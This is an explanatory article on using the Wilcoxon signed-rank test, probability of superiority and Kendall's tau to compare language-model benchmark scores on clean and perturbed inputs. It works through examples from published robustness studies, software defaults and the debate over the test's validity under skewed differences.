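# Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, probability of superiority and Kendall's tau for comparing AI outputs on clean and corrupted inputs

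## What is compared when a model is tested on clean and corrupted inputs

Robustness testing measures how much an AI system's performance changes when its inputs are changed in a defined way. A researcher runs the system twice on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The first run uses the original inputs (the clean condition), and the second uses the same inputs after a change such as typos, image noise, synonyms or reordered syntax (the corrupted condition). Researchers often report three statistics together. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, checks whether scores shifted between the two conditions. The probability of superiority is the chance that a corrupted-input score exceeds a clean one. Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, measures how well two rankings of the same systems agree. The three can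 support different conclusions about the same data without any of them being wrong.

### The same items, scored twice

The basic quantity is the paired difference d, which is the corrupted score minus the clean score for the same unit. A unit can be a single question or a whole model. When higher scores are better, a negative d means worse performance on the corrupted inputs.

The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on the corruption. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) apply edits that should not change the task: typos and split words, extra context such as a persona, stray characters around the prompt, and paraphrases. They count an edit as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to solve it. A language model and three human annotators checked samples of the edited items, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all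 the crucial information. A loss of accuracy under edits like these is therefore mostly due to the model.

Other studies remove information on purpose. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, delete every noun or shuffle the words in tests where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. A system that reads the sentences would be expected to do much worse on these inputs, so a small drop is suspicious. Without nouns, the models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, an older benchmark of this kind, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that MNLI contains cues that survive the deletion. The same d of minus five points could therefore count against the model in one study and against the benchmark in the other.

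### Why pairing removes item difficulty

A model's scores differ far more from item to item than a typical corruption changes any one of them. Suppose a model scores 95, 80, 60, 40 and 20 on five clean items, and 91, 77, 54, 37 and 15 on the corrupted versions. The averages are 59 and 54.8, and the gap of 4.2 is small compared with the 75-point range of the clean scores. Comparing each item with its own corrupted version shows that all five scores dropped, by 3 to 6 points each.

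The variance of the differences expresses this exactly:

Var(d) = Var(clean) + Var(corrupted) − 2Cov(clean, corrupted)

The covariance is large and positive when items that score high in one condition also score high in the other. For the five items, the two variances are 724 and about 741, and the covariance is 731.8, so Var(d) is about 1.4. An analyst who ignored the pairing would use the sum of the two variances, about 1,465. Nearly all of that sum comes from differences in difficulty between items, which both conditions share and which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

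When the two conditions have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the formula simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ), so pairing removes a fraction ρ of the variance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so pairing halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller reports a reduction of one third, to 1/9, but this seems to be an error, since the formula in the same paper gives 1/12.

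Miller's case concerns two models answering the same questions, as does the school exam analogy in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. Giving both students the same exam rules out that explanation. Wang measures the benefit of pairing on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions. At 50% accuracy, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points to pass the usual significance threshold without pairing, and by about 8 with it. One model should usually agree with itself across two versions of an item more than two different models agree, so the benefit is probably larger in a robustness study, at least for mild corruptions.

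Pairing does not remove the noise that arises because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so some differences would be non-zero even if the input were unchanged. In Wang's data, this noise is typically larger than the variation from question difficulty that remains after pairing. Averaging several answers per question reduces it, and on HumanEval pairing and averaging together lower the detectable difference to 2–4 points. Romanou and colleagues similarly split the variance of right-or-wrong scores into a part from items that are consistently easy or hard and a part from items whose outcome changes between versions of the prompt. Because they ran each prompt once, they treat the second part as an upper bound on the effect of the edits.

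### Kinds of score, and when a higher number is bad

The simplest scores give each item 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so d can only be −1, 0 or +1, and for most items it is 0. Accuracy is the average of these scores. Corrupted input sometimes makes a model give one answer more often, which accuracy can hide. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of clean MNLI items and to 87% of items without nouns. The model kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, and 49% after a correction for how often it gave that answer.

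Graded scores give partial credit based, for example, on the overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer, or on the share of several attempts that succeed. These scores are often unevenly distributed. The pass rates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) cluster near 0% and 100%, which produces many small differences and a few very large ones. For this reason, the paper uses the signed-rank test to compare two differently trained versions of a model on the same problems.

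Judge ratings come from a person or, increasingly, from another language model. AMEGA, a benchmark of adherence to medical guidelines, has 1,337 scoring criteria for free-text answers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* used GPT-4o for the grading. A change in the rating can then come from the answer or the judge.

For all of these, a higher number is normally better. The reverse is true of error rates, hallucination rates and ratings of harm, where a positive d or a high probability of superiority indicates deterioration.

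Uncertainty scores are harder to interpret because the desired direction of change depends on the corruption. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images. The study blurs the image or makes the question unclear, then records the share of items whose uncertainty score rises. If the blur hides the object, the model should be less certain, so the score should rise. A rise would be a false alarm if the edit left the answer intact. A confidence score should instead fall when information is lost.

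Wang and colleagues' measure resembles a paired probability of superiority, the chance that a unit's corrupted score exceeds its own clean score, except that ties count as zero instead of one half. They also replace 0.5 as the neutral point with a noise level, the share of scores that rise between two batches of answers to the same clean input. For edits that preserved the answer, the measure stayed within 0.02 of this noise level.

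### Null hypothesis, p-value, error rates and effect size

Suppose a model scores lower on nine of ten corrupted items and higher on one, with an average drop of 3 points. The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, usually that there is no effect. Here it is that the corruption makes no systematic difference, so each item's score is as likely to rise as to fall, like a fair coin toss. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses, 22 split nine to one or more unevenly, in either direction. That proportion, 0.021, is the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this far from what the null hypothesis predicts, if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions all hold.

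A p-value of 0.021 is calculated by assuming that the corruption is harmless, so it does not mean there is a 2.1% chance that the corruption is harmless. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations, and the first is that the p-value gives the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation also assumes that the ten items are independent and that nobody picked this result out of many because it looked striking. A small p-value may be due to a failure of either assumption.

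Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below 0.05. The Type I error rate is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. With ten items, a rule that rejects when nine or ten changes go in the same direction has a Type I error rate of 2.1%. Also rejecting at eight raises the rate to 10.9%, so no version of the rule has a rate of exactly 5%.

Power is how often a test detects an effect of a given size. If the corruption lowers the score on 80% of items, the ten-item test detects this 38% of the time. With twenty items and the same 0.05 threshold, power rises to 80%. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives 0.20 as the usual accepted probability of missing a real effect, which corresponds to 80% power.

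Effect size is how large the change is, such as the 3-point drop or the nine items out of ten. The p-value depends on both the effect size and the amount of data. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both observed a difference of exactly 3. In one, the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is 2 and the p-value is 0.13. In the other, the standard error is 1 and the p-value is 0.003. A reader who looked only at significance would think the results conflicted, even though the observed effect was the same.

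### Shift, superiority and order

The signed-rank test is used to test whether scores shifted. The probability of superiority measures how often scores on corrupted inputs beat scores on clean ones. Kendall's tau measures how well the order of the systems was preserved. It is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. An example with six invented models shows how independent the three results can be.

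| Model | Clean | After a uniform drop | After a mixed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 73 |
| B | 74 | 69 | 81 |
| C | 68 | 63 | 61 |
| D | 61 | 56 | 68 |
| E | 55 | 50 | 48 |
| F | 47 | 42 | 54 |

In the uniform case, every model loses 5 points. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.031, the smallest possible with six pairs, and the paired probability of superiority is 0, where 0.5 is neutral. The models' ranking does not change, so tau is 1.

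In the mixed change, three models lose 7 points and three gain 7, so the average difference is zero, the signed-rank test detects no shift, and the paired probability of superiority is 0.5. But A and B swap ranks, as do C and D, and E and F. Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 keep their order and 3 reverse it, so tau is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. Someone choosing between these models would care much more about the second case than the first, while someone who has already deployed model A and wants to know how messy input will affect its score would care about both.

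### The running example: 23 models on reworded benchmarks

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models, from about 0.3 billion to about 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. The paper appeared in February 2026 and in the proceedings of the LREC conference that May.

- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored by accuracy. The paper's overview of the benchmarks gives 15,858 questions, although its text calls MMLU a 14,000-question test.
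- SQuAD requires the model to find an answer in a Wikipedia passage. The study used a sample of 1,000 questions, scored by exact match and by two measures that give partial credit.
- AMEGA has 135 open-ended questions on 20 clinical cases. A language model grades the answers, with a maximum of 50 points per case.

Each benchmark was corrupted in two ways. For the lexical corruption, a version of Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms, with instructions to preserve the meaning and any technical terms. For the syntactic corruption, a parser identified the parts of each sentence and the rearrangements its grammar allowed, such as changing active to passive voice, and the same model made one of those changes. The authors set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0 to keep answers as repeatable as possible.

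The synonyms may not fully preserve the meaning. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", which the lexical version changes to "Ladder of necessities". The first phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the second. Part of the drop on the lexical version could therefore reflect lost information.

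McNemar's test, the paired test for right-or-wrong outcomes, compares a single model's answers before and after the change, with questions as the units. The signed-rank test and Kendall's tau use one clean and one corrupted score per model, so they have 23 pairs however many questions the benchmark contains, and those pairs may not be independent because the models are related. The paper attributes all the significance marks on individual models to McNemar's test, including those for AMEGA. AMEGA's scores are graded and would first have to be converted to right-or-wrong outcomes, and it is unclear whether this was done.

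The mean drops across the 23 models were:

| Benchmark | Synonyms | Syntax |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, percentage points) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (word-overlap score F1, percentage points) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

AMEGA is scored out of 50, so its drops look smaller than they would on a hundred-point scale, where they would be 2.5 and about 1.1 points. Synonym changes lower scores more than syntactic changes on every benchmark, though the two drops are fairly close on SQuAD.

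Kostić and colleagues report a drop as a positive number, whereas d is negative for a drop. Their entry of 10.2 for GPT-5-Nano on MMLU with synonyms is therefore a d of −10.2, a fall from 69.6 to 59.4. Their entry of −0.3 for gemma-3-270m-it, the smallest model, is the only gain in that column. It is poor evidence of robustness because the model scored 13.3% on clean four-option questions, where guessing would get about 25%, so its score had very little room to fall.

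## How the Wilcoxon signed-rank test works, step by step

The signed-rank test uses only the signs of the paired differences d and the order of their sizes, so the result would stay the same if the largest difference grew from a 4-point drop to a 40-point drop. The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so a drop of any given size is as likely as a gain of that size.

### The procedure

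1. Subtract the clean score from the corrupted score for each unit.
2. Set aside the units whose score did not change. This was Wilcoxon's own advice, and there are alternatives.
3. Rank the other differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest. Differences of equal size share the average of the ranks they occupy.
4. Add the ranks of the gains to get W+, and the ranks of the drops to get W−.
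5. Compare W+ with the values it would take if a coin toss decided every sign.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, illustrates the test with data from Wilcoxon's 1945 paper on the height differences between cross-fertilised and self-fertilised corn plants in 15 pairs: 6, 8, 14, 16, 23, 24, 28, 29, 41, −48, 49, 56, 60, −67 and 75. Ranked from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, the two negative differences are 10th and 14th, so W− is 24. The ranks from 1 to 15 add up to 120, so W+ is the remaining 96.

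Because the total is fixed, either sum determines the other, and programs differ in which number they print. For a two-sided test, SciPy prints the smaller sum, here 24. The statistics language R prints W+ under the name V, here 96. *Bayesian Latent-Normal Inference for the Rank Sum Test, the Signed Rank Test* (van Doorn, Ly and colleagues, 2017) uses W+ minus W−, here 72.

The test subtracts the paired scores before ranking the differences, so the scale of the scores matters. A fall from 90% to 85% is smaller than a fall from 50% to 44% in percentage points, but larger in log-odds. Transforming the scores leaves the test unaffected only when the transformation preserves the signs of the differences and the order of their absolute sizes, although van Doorn and colleagues describe the test as unaffected by transformations such as taking logarithms.

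### From rank sums to a p-value

With three differences, the ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and there are 2³ = 8 equally likely sign patterns. These patterns give W+ values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6. With 15 differences, there are 32,768 patterns. In the corn data, 676 of them give a W− of 24 or less, and by symmetry another 676 give a W− of 96 or more, so the exact two-sided p-value is 1,352/32,768, or 0.041.

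Software can count the sign patterns that give each value of W+ without listing them. If the largest rank, n, belongs to a drop, the gains among the other n − 1 ranks must add up to W+. If it belongs to a gain, they must add up to W+ − n. Adding the counts for these two cases gives the count for n ranks, so a program can build up the distribution one rank at a time.

For larger samples a normal curve is a good approximation. Under the null hypothesis each rank r has an even chance of entering W+, so it contributes r/2 to the mean and r²/4 to the variance. Summing over the ranks from 1 to n gives

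mean = n(n + 1)/4

variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24

For the corn plants the mean is 60 and the variance is 310. The sum of 24 is therefore 2.04 standard deviations below the mean, and the p-value is again 0.041.

Ties reduce the variance. When t differences share an average rank, the sum of their ranks stays the same but the sum of the squared ranks falls by (t³ − t)/12. The variance therefore falls by

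(t³ − t)/48

for each group of ties. A pair of tied values lowers it by only 0.125, which hardly matters, but right-or-wrong scores produce enormous groups. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the corruption turns 60 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones. All 90 non-zero differences have size 1 and share the rank 45.5. Without the tie correction z is −2.75 and the p-value is 0.006. With it, z is −3.16 and the p-value is 0.0016. The corrected z equals (30 − 60)/√90, the same as in McNemar's test without a continuity correction.

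### The AMEGA example

On AMEGA, the medical guideline benchmark, Kostić and colleagues print the drop for each of the 23 models after the syntactic changes. With the signs reversed to give d, there are 16 drops, 5 gains and 2 zeros. The largest gains are 0.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.7 for gemma-3-12b-it. The two models with no printed change are GPT-OSS-20b and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without these two, 21 differences remain to be ranked:

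| Size of d | Drops | Gains | Ranks occupied | Shared rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 5–6 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 7–9 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 10–11 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 13–15 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 0 | 16–17 | 16.5 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 0 | 19–20 | 19.5 |
| 1.7 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 21 |

The gains have ranks 2, 2, 4, 10.5 and 12, so W+ is 30.5. The 21 ranks add up to 21 × 22/2 = 231, which leaves 200.5 for W−. The nine largest changes are all drops, and their ranks make up more than two thirds of W−.

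Under the null hypothesis the mean of W+ is 21 × 22/4 = 115.5. The variance before the tie correction is 21 × 22 × 43/24 = 827.75. Three groups of three ties and four groups of two lower it by exactly 2, to 825.75, and the standard deviation is 28.74. Then

z = (30.5 − 115.5)/28.74 = −2.96

and the two-sided p-value is 0.0031. The exact calculation gives a smaller value. Of the 2,097,152 sign patterns, 2,014 have a W+ of 30.5 or less, and doubling that share gives 0.0019. The normal curve overstates the p-value here because its tails are thicker than those of the exact distribution. Both results agree with the paper, which marks this shift as significant at the 0.01 level but not at 0.001.

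These figures come from drops rounded to one decimal place. At full precision, most of the ties and both zeros would probably disappear. The missing decimals could only determine the order within each tied group and the signs of the two zeros, because correct rounding never reverses the order of two values. For all 23 models, W+ would be 45 in the case least favourable to finding a drop and 39 in the most favourable case. The normal approximation gives p-values of 0.0047 and 0.0026 for these cases, so rounding cannot change the paper's conclusion. Both p-values assume that the 23 models are independent.

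### Unchanged scores

Zero differences are much more common when the units are items instead of models. Many corruptions are too mild to change the model's answer, so the score stays the same. Even when the answer changes, a judge using a five-point scale will often give both versions the same rating. In the example with 1,000 questions, 910 differences are zero.

The number of pairs in a study can therefore be much larger than the number the test uses. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked 14 physicians to rate two interfaces for searching health records, one of which was conversational and allowed follow-up questions. For the physicians' confidence in using the interface on their own, they report a z of −2.37, a p-value of 0.018 and an effect size r of −0.89. They drop zeros and define r as z divided by the square root of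 the number of non-zero differences, so there must be about seven non-zero differences. Half of the physicians apparently scored the two interfaces equally. Since −2.37 is also the most extreme z that seven differences can produce, the other seven must all have scored the conversational interface higher. The result is still evidence for that interface, but it would be the same however many physicians had scored the two equally.

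In 1959 the statistician John Pratt showed that dropping zeros can make the test behave perversely. Zeros are usually dropped because an unchanged unit gives no information about the direction of change. Pratt's example has 13 differences: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. Without the zero, the one negative difference has rank 12, and the one-sided p-value for an upward shift is 0.0171. Lowering all 13 values by 0.5 should weaken the evidence for an upward shift, but the p-value falls to 0.0133, because the former zero is now ranked as a small negative difference and the other ranks move up by one. At a threshold of 0.015, the improvement would be significant with the lowered values but not with the original ones.

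Pratt solved this by ranking the zeros along with the other differences and then discarding the zeros' ranks. With this method, the p-value in his example rises from 0.0120 to 0.0133 when the values fall, as it should.

On AMEGA the two zeros take ranks 1 and 2, and every other rank rises by 2. With five gains and 16 drops, W+ becomes 40.5 and W− becomes 232.5. The mean and variance also need an adjustment. If n now includes the zeros and k is the number of zeros, the formulas are

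mean = [n(n + 1) − k(k + 1)]/4

variance = [n(n + 1)(2n + 1) − k(k + 1)(2k + 1)]/24, minus the tie correction

The mean is 136.5 and the variance is 1,077.75, which gives a z of −2.92 and a p-value of 0.0035. The exact p-value is 0.0023.

A third method splits the zeros' ranks equally between the two sums. Here the zeros' ranks add up to 3, so each sum gains 1.5, which brings W+ to 42. The mean also rises by 1.5, so W+ is as far from the mean as under Pratt's method, and the p-value is again 0.0035.

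The choice between dropping zeros and using Pratt's method matters little for two zeros in 23 differences. It can matter more when there are many zeros and the changes vary in size. With 90 zeros and ten changes, the changes have ranks from 91 to 100 under Pratt's method, instead of 1 to 10 when the zeros are dropped. The largest change then counts only about 10% more than the smallest, and the test comes close to counting gains and drops. If the non-zero differences all have the same size, as with right-or-wrong scores, both methods give the same z.

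Which of these two methods has more power depends on the distribution. For example, Pratt's method does better when the alternative has equally spaced outcomes whose probabilities rise steadily from the lowest outcome to the highest, while dropping zeros does better for some binomial distributions. For ratings on a scale with equally spaced categories, Pratt's method is more likely to keep the Type I error rate at its intended level, so it is a sensible choice for judge ratings. Studies should report the number of zeros whichever method they use.

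### What SciPy and R do by default

SciPy drops zeros. It calculates an exact p-value for up to 50 differences if there are no ties or zeros. If there are ties or zeros, it goes through all the sign patterns for up to 13 differences and uses the normal approximation for more. SciPy's documentation warns that this approximation may not be very accurate just above 13 differences, and suggests a permutation test, which estimates the p-value from a large random sample of sign patterns.

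R used to switch to the normal approximation whenever the data contained a tie or a zero. In September 2025 the R Project (2025) announced exact p-values for tied data. R now calculates them by default for fewer than 50 values, according to the R Project's help page for version 4.6.0, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*. The exact calculation keeps zeros, following Pratt. According to the development version of the help page, the normal approximation will also keep them from version 4.7.0.

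For the AMEGA differences, the options give these results:

| Zeros | Reference distribution | W+ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Normal (SciPy's default) | 30.5 | 0.0031 |
| Dropped | Normal, continuity-corrected (R before 4.6.0) | 30.5 | 0.0033 |
| Dropped | Exact | 30.5 | 0.0019 |
| Pratt | Normal | 40.5 | 0.0035 |
| Pratt | Exact (R 4.6.0) | 40.5 | 0.0023 |
| Split | Normal | 42 | 0.0035 |

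A continuity correction moves the rank sum half a unit towards its mean, because the normal approximation is continuous and the rank sum is discrete. R applies the correction by default, but SciPy does not.

In very small samples, the approximation can give a p-value lower than the exact test can produce. CRAN's *Package Check Results for Maintainer ‘Peter Dalgaard’*, a log from the archive of R packages, compares old and new output for a test on data with a zero difference. The old approximation gave a p-value of 0.059, and the exact calculation gives 0.0625 (2/32). All five non-zero differences had the same sign, which gives the smallest exact p-value possible with five differences.

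R can also refine the normal approximation with an Edgeworth series, which adds up to three terms. *R 4.6.1 is released* (Dalgaard, 2026) lists a fix for a factor missing from this option's p-values, so anyone who used the option in version 4.6.0 should rerun the analysis.

Computers also store most decimals inexactly, so two differences that should be equal may not be. SciPy's documentation gives an example with four pairs, where three of the differences have a true size of 0.05. If SciPy does the subtraction itself, it treats the three as different sizes, and the one-sided p-value is 0.5625. If the differences are rounded first, the three tie and the p-value is 0.5. The same can happen with accuracies such as 0.594 and 0.696. The remedy is to calculate the differences and round them to a sensible number of decimals before passing them to the test. In May 2026 the R Project (2026) changed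 the default in its development version so that R compares only the first seven significant digits when it looks for ties, and treats differences very close to zero as zeros.

### The size of the shift

Another way to calculate W+ is to count the positive Walsh averages, which also give the signed-rank test's matching estimate of how far scores moved. A Walsh average is the mean of two differences, or of one difference with itself. For the differences −1, 3 and 4, the six Walsh averages are −1, 3, 4, 1, 1.5 and 3.5. Five are positive, so W+ is 5, the same as the sum of the positive differences' ranks, 2 + 3.

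The two numbers agree because the average of two differences takes the sign of the one that is larger in absolute value. A gain with rank r is at least as large as r of the differences, counting itself, and its average with each of them is positive, so it contributes r positive averages. Summing these over all the gains gives W+. An average of exactly zero counts as one half. The 21 non-zero AMEGA differences have 231 Walsh averages, of which 29 are positive and 3 are zero, which gives 29 + 1.5 = 30.5.

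If the corruption shifted every score by the same amount, subtracting that amount from each d should leave differences that balance around zero, with as many positive Walsh averages as negative ones. Subtracting the median of the Walsh averages achieves this balance, so the median serves as an estimate of the shift. It is called the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, after Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who proposed it in 1963.

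The 23 AMEGA differences, including the zeros, have 276 Walsh averages. The two in the middle are both −0.55, so the estimated shift is a drop of 0.55 points out of 50. A 95% confidence interval contains every shift that the test would not reject at the 0.05 level. For 23 untied differences, its ends are the 74th lowest and 74th highest Walsh averages, which are −0.85 and −0.25 here. The ties make this interval approximate. Dropping the two unchanged models before calculating the estimate would make it −0.65 and exaggerate the typical drop.

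The Hodges–Lehmann estimate estimates the pseudomedian, the median of the average of two independent draws from the distribution of d. When that distribution is symmetric, the pseudomedian equals the median, and also the mean if there is one. In a skewed distribution, all three can differ. If losses followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 points, the median loss would be 6.9 and the pseudomedian 8.4. Skewness can also affect the test, since the null hypothesis includes symmetry. The AMEGA differences show little sign of skewness, with a mean of −0.55 and a median of −0.6.

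The pseudomedian of the differences is also not the difference between the two medians. The median AMEGA score falls by 0.7, from 35.1 on the clean questions to 34.4 on the corrupted ones.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is much less useful when most scores do not change. In the example with 1,000 questions, 91% of the differences are zero, so about 83% of the Walsh averages are means of two zeros. The estimate is therefore exactly zero, even though accuracy fell by 3 percentage points and the test gives a p-value of 0.0016. The mean difference is a better summary for data like these.

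### Efficiency compared with the t-test

The paired t-test compares the mean difference with its standard error, so it uses the exact sizes of the differences, which the signed-rank test ignores. Ignoring them loses little power when the differences follow a normal distribution. Van Doorn and colleagues give the signed-rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test in that case as 3/π, or about 0.955. In large samples, the t-test would therefore need about 955 pairs to match the power of the signed-rank test with 1,000.

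When large differences are more common than under a normal distribution, the signed-rank test can need fewer pairs than the t-test. Its efficiency relative to the t-test is 1.097 for the logistic distribution, whose tails are slightly heavier than normal, and 1.5 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Van Doorn and colleagues list these figures for the unpaired version of the test, but the same formula applies to paired differences. Hodges and Lehmann showed in 1956 that the efficiency never falls below 0.864 for a shift in a continuous, symmetric distribution. Under those conditions, the signed-rank test loses the equivalent of at most about 14% of the sample and can gain far more.

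The paired t-test and the signed-rank test give nearly the same results on the AMEGA differences. The p-value is 0.0011 for the t-test and 0.0019 for the exact signed-rank test without zeros. The t-test's 95% interval for the mean also runs from −0.85 to −0.25.

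## When the signed-rank test suits the data and when another paired test does

Non-normal scores are a weak reason to choose the signed-rank test, though researchers often give this reason. The main alternative, the paired t-test, works for most non-normal data once there are enough items, whereas the signed-rank test depends on the differences being symmetric, and asymmetry does more harm as the sample grows.

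### The usual case for the test

AI systems' scores are bounded, clustered at certain values and prone to outliers. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), Janez Demšar recommended the signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers, and the advice became standard in machine learning. In his comparisons, each pair of scores came from a whole data set, and a study might have a dozen or two data sets. A two-point gain on an easy data set may not mean the same as one on a hard data set. The signed-rank test ranks the differences by size instead of using their exact values, so a single extreme data set has limited influence.

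Scores on single items can produce outliers too. In one experiment in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, the models answered each question 20 times, so each question's share of correct answers is a multiple of 5%. A question that went from nearly always solved to nearly never solved would produce a very large difference, even if most questions' scores barely changed.

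As far as power goes, outliers are a good argument for the signed-rank test, which can need fewer pairs than the t-test when large differences are common. They are a much weaker argument when it comes to Type I errors. The t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error:

t = mean(d) / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. For the p-value to be accurate, the mean has to be roughly normal, but the individual differences do not. The central limit theorem says that means of large samples become approximately normal if the variance is finite. Differences between bounded scores always have a finite variance, so in large samples the bounds are a reason to trust the t-test.

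### Urbano's case against the test

In *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, Urbano (2026) argues that researchers who evaluate search engines should abandon the signed-rank test. Surveys of conferences in that field found it in about 25% of papers and the t-test in about 65%.

Urbano blames textbooks for the signed-rank test's popularity. Of 25 statistics textbooks, 18 say that non-parametric methods, which include the signed-rank test, avoid assumptions of some kind, and nine call them "distribution-free". Only about half mention that the signed-rank test assumes symmetric differences. Only two specify that the t-test requires the mean to be roughly normally distributed, and ten discuss how the t-test behaves in large samples. A reader could easily conclude that non-normal scores rule out the t-test and that the signed-rank test is safe for any data.

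To test the effect of asymmetry, Urbano simulated 100,000 samples at each of several sizes from a skewed distribution with a mean of zero. A test of the mean should reject 5% of the time at the 0.05 threshold. The signed-rank test rejected 11.7% of the time with 50 differences, 62.9% with 500, and every time with 5,000. The t-test rejected 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.0% of the time at the same sizes.

The signed-rank test gets worse because W+ counts positive Walsh averages. With n differences there are about n²/2 of these averages. Let p be the chance that two randomly chosen differences have a positive average. W+ is then about pn²/2, while the test expects n²/4, and its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is about √(n³/12). Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

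z ≈ √(3n) × (p − ½)

Symmetry around zero makes p equal to ½. In a skewed distribution, p can differ from ½ even when the mean is zero, and z then grows with the square root of the sample size.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how skewed real differences are. Urbano took 1,209 sets of results from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, and compared every two systems that had entered the same competition. This gave 53,703 pairs of systems. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, with 0 for a symmetric one. The next simulations used skewness values from roughly the 25th to the 99.9th percentile of those pairs, again with a true mean of zero:

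| Skewness | Percentile among the pairs | Signed-rank, n = 50 | Signed-rank, n = 500 | Signed-rank, n = 5,000 | t-test, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25th | 5.2% | 7.7% | 32.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 50th | 6.1% | 15.6% | 84.1% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 75th | 9.2% | 45.2% | 100% | 5.4% |
| 1.5 | 90th | 14.1% | 75.7% | 100% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 99th | 31.6% | 99.2% | 100% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 99.9th | 49.3% | 100% | 100% | 9.8% |

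Heavy tails and lumpy scores did little harm to the signed-rank test or the t-test when there were 50 or more differences and their distribution was symmetric. The features that usually lead researchers to choose the signed-rank test therefore do not invalidate the t-test under these conditions.

Urbano's conclusion that the signed-rank test is bound to fail seems too strong for search evaluations, which typically use about 50 queries. With 50 queries and the median skewness, the test's error rate is 6.1%. Some of the measured skewness is also noise, since samples of 50 from a normal distribution have a median absolute skewness of about 0.2. But AI benchmarks often have thousands of items, and at that size even mild skewness is a serious problem.

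The 23 AMEGA differences, with a skewness of about 0.1, are a much safer case.

Urbano also describes the signed-rank test as a test of the median, which is correct only when the distribution is symmetric. For skewed distributions, the test is sensitive to the pseudomedian.

### Why other simulations favoured the test

Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, made the opposite recommendation. They built statistical models of the scores that 268 TREC systems gave to relevant and irrelevant documents for each query. They simulated the null hypothesis by drawing two sets of results from the same model, and a real improvement by raising the typical score of relevant documents by up to 30%.

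The signed-rank test rejected a true null hypothesis about 5% of the time, as it should. It also detected real improvements more often than the t-test, the bootstrap or a permutation test. *Testing the Tests* (Parapar, Losada and Barreiro, 2021) used a different simulation method, again found the signed-rank test the most reliable, and recommended it as the standard choice.

Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, found that the signed-rank test made too many Type I errors, and that larger samples made this worse. They simulated new queries for a fixed pair of systems, whereas Parapar and colleagues simulated new results for fixed queries. Under their null hypothesis, the two systems had the same distribution of scores, and so the same mean, but they could do well on different queries.

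Paired differences can be asymmetric even when both conditions have the same score distribution. Suppose three items score 60, 70 and 80 in the clean condition and 70, 80 and 60 in the corrupted condition. The two histograms are identical, but the differences are +10, +10 and −20. Their mean is zero, but there are twice as many gains as drops.

*Testing the Tests* attributed the disagreement to the score distributions used in the 2019 simulations, which it said favoured the t-test. Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021) checked this on the 2019 data in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*. The t-test's Type I error rate stayed close to the intended 5% with every family of score distributions, including flexible ones that assume no particular shape.

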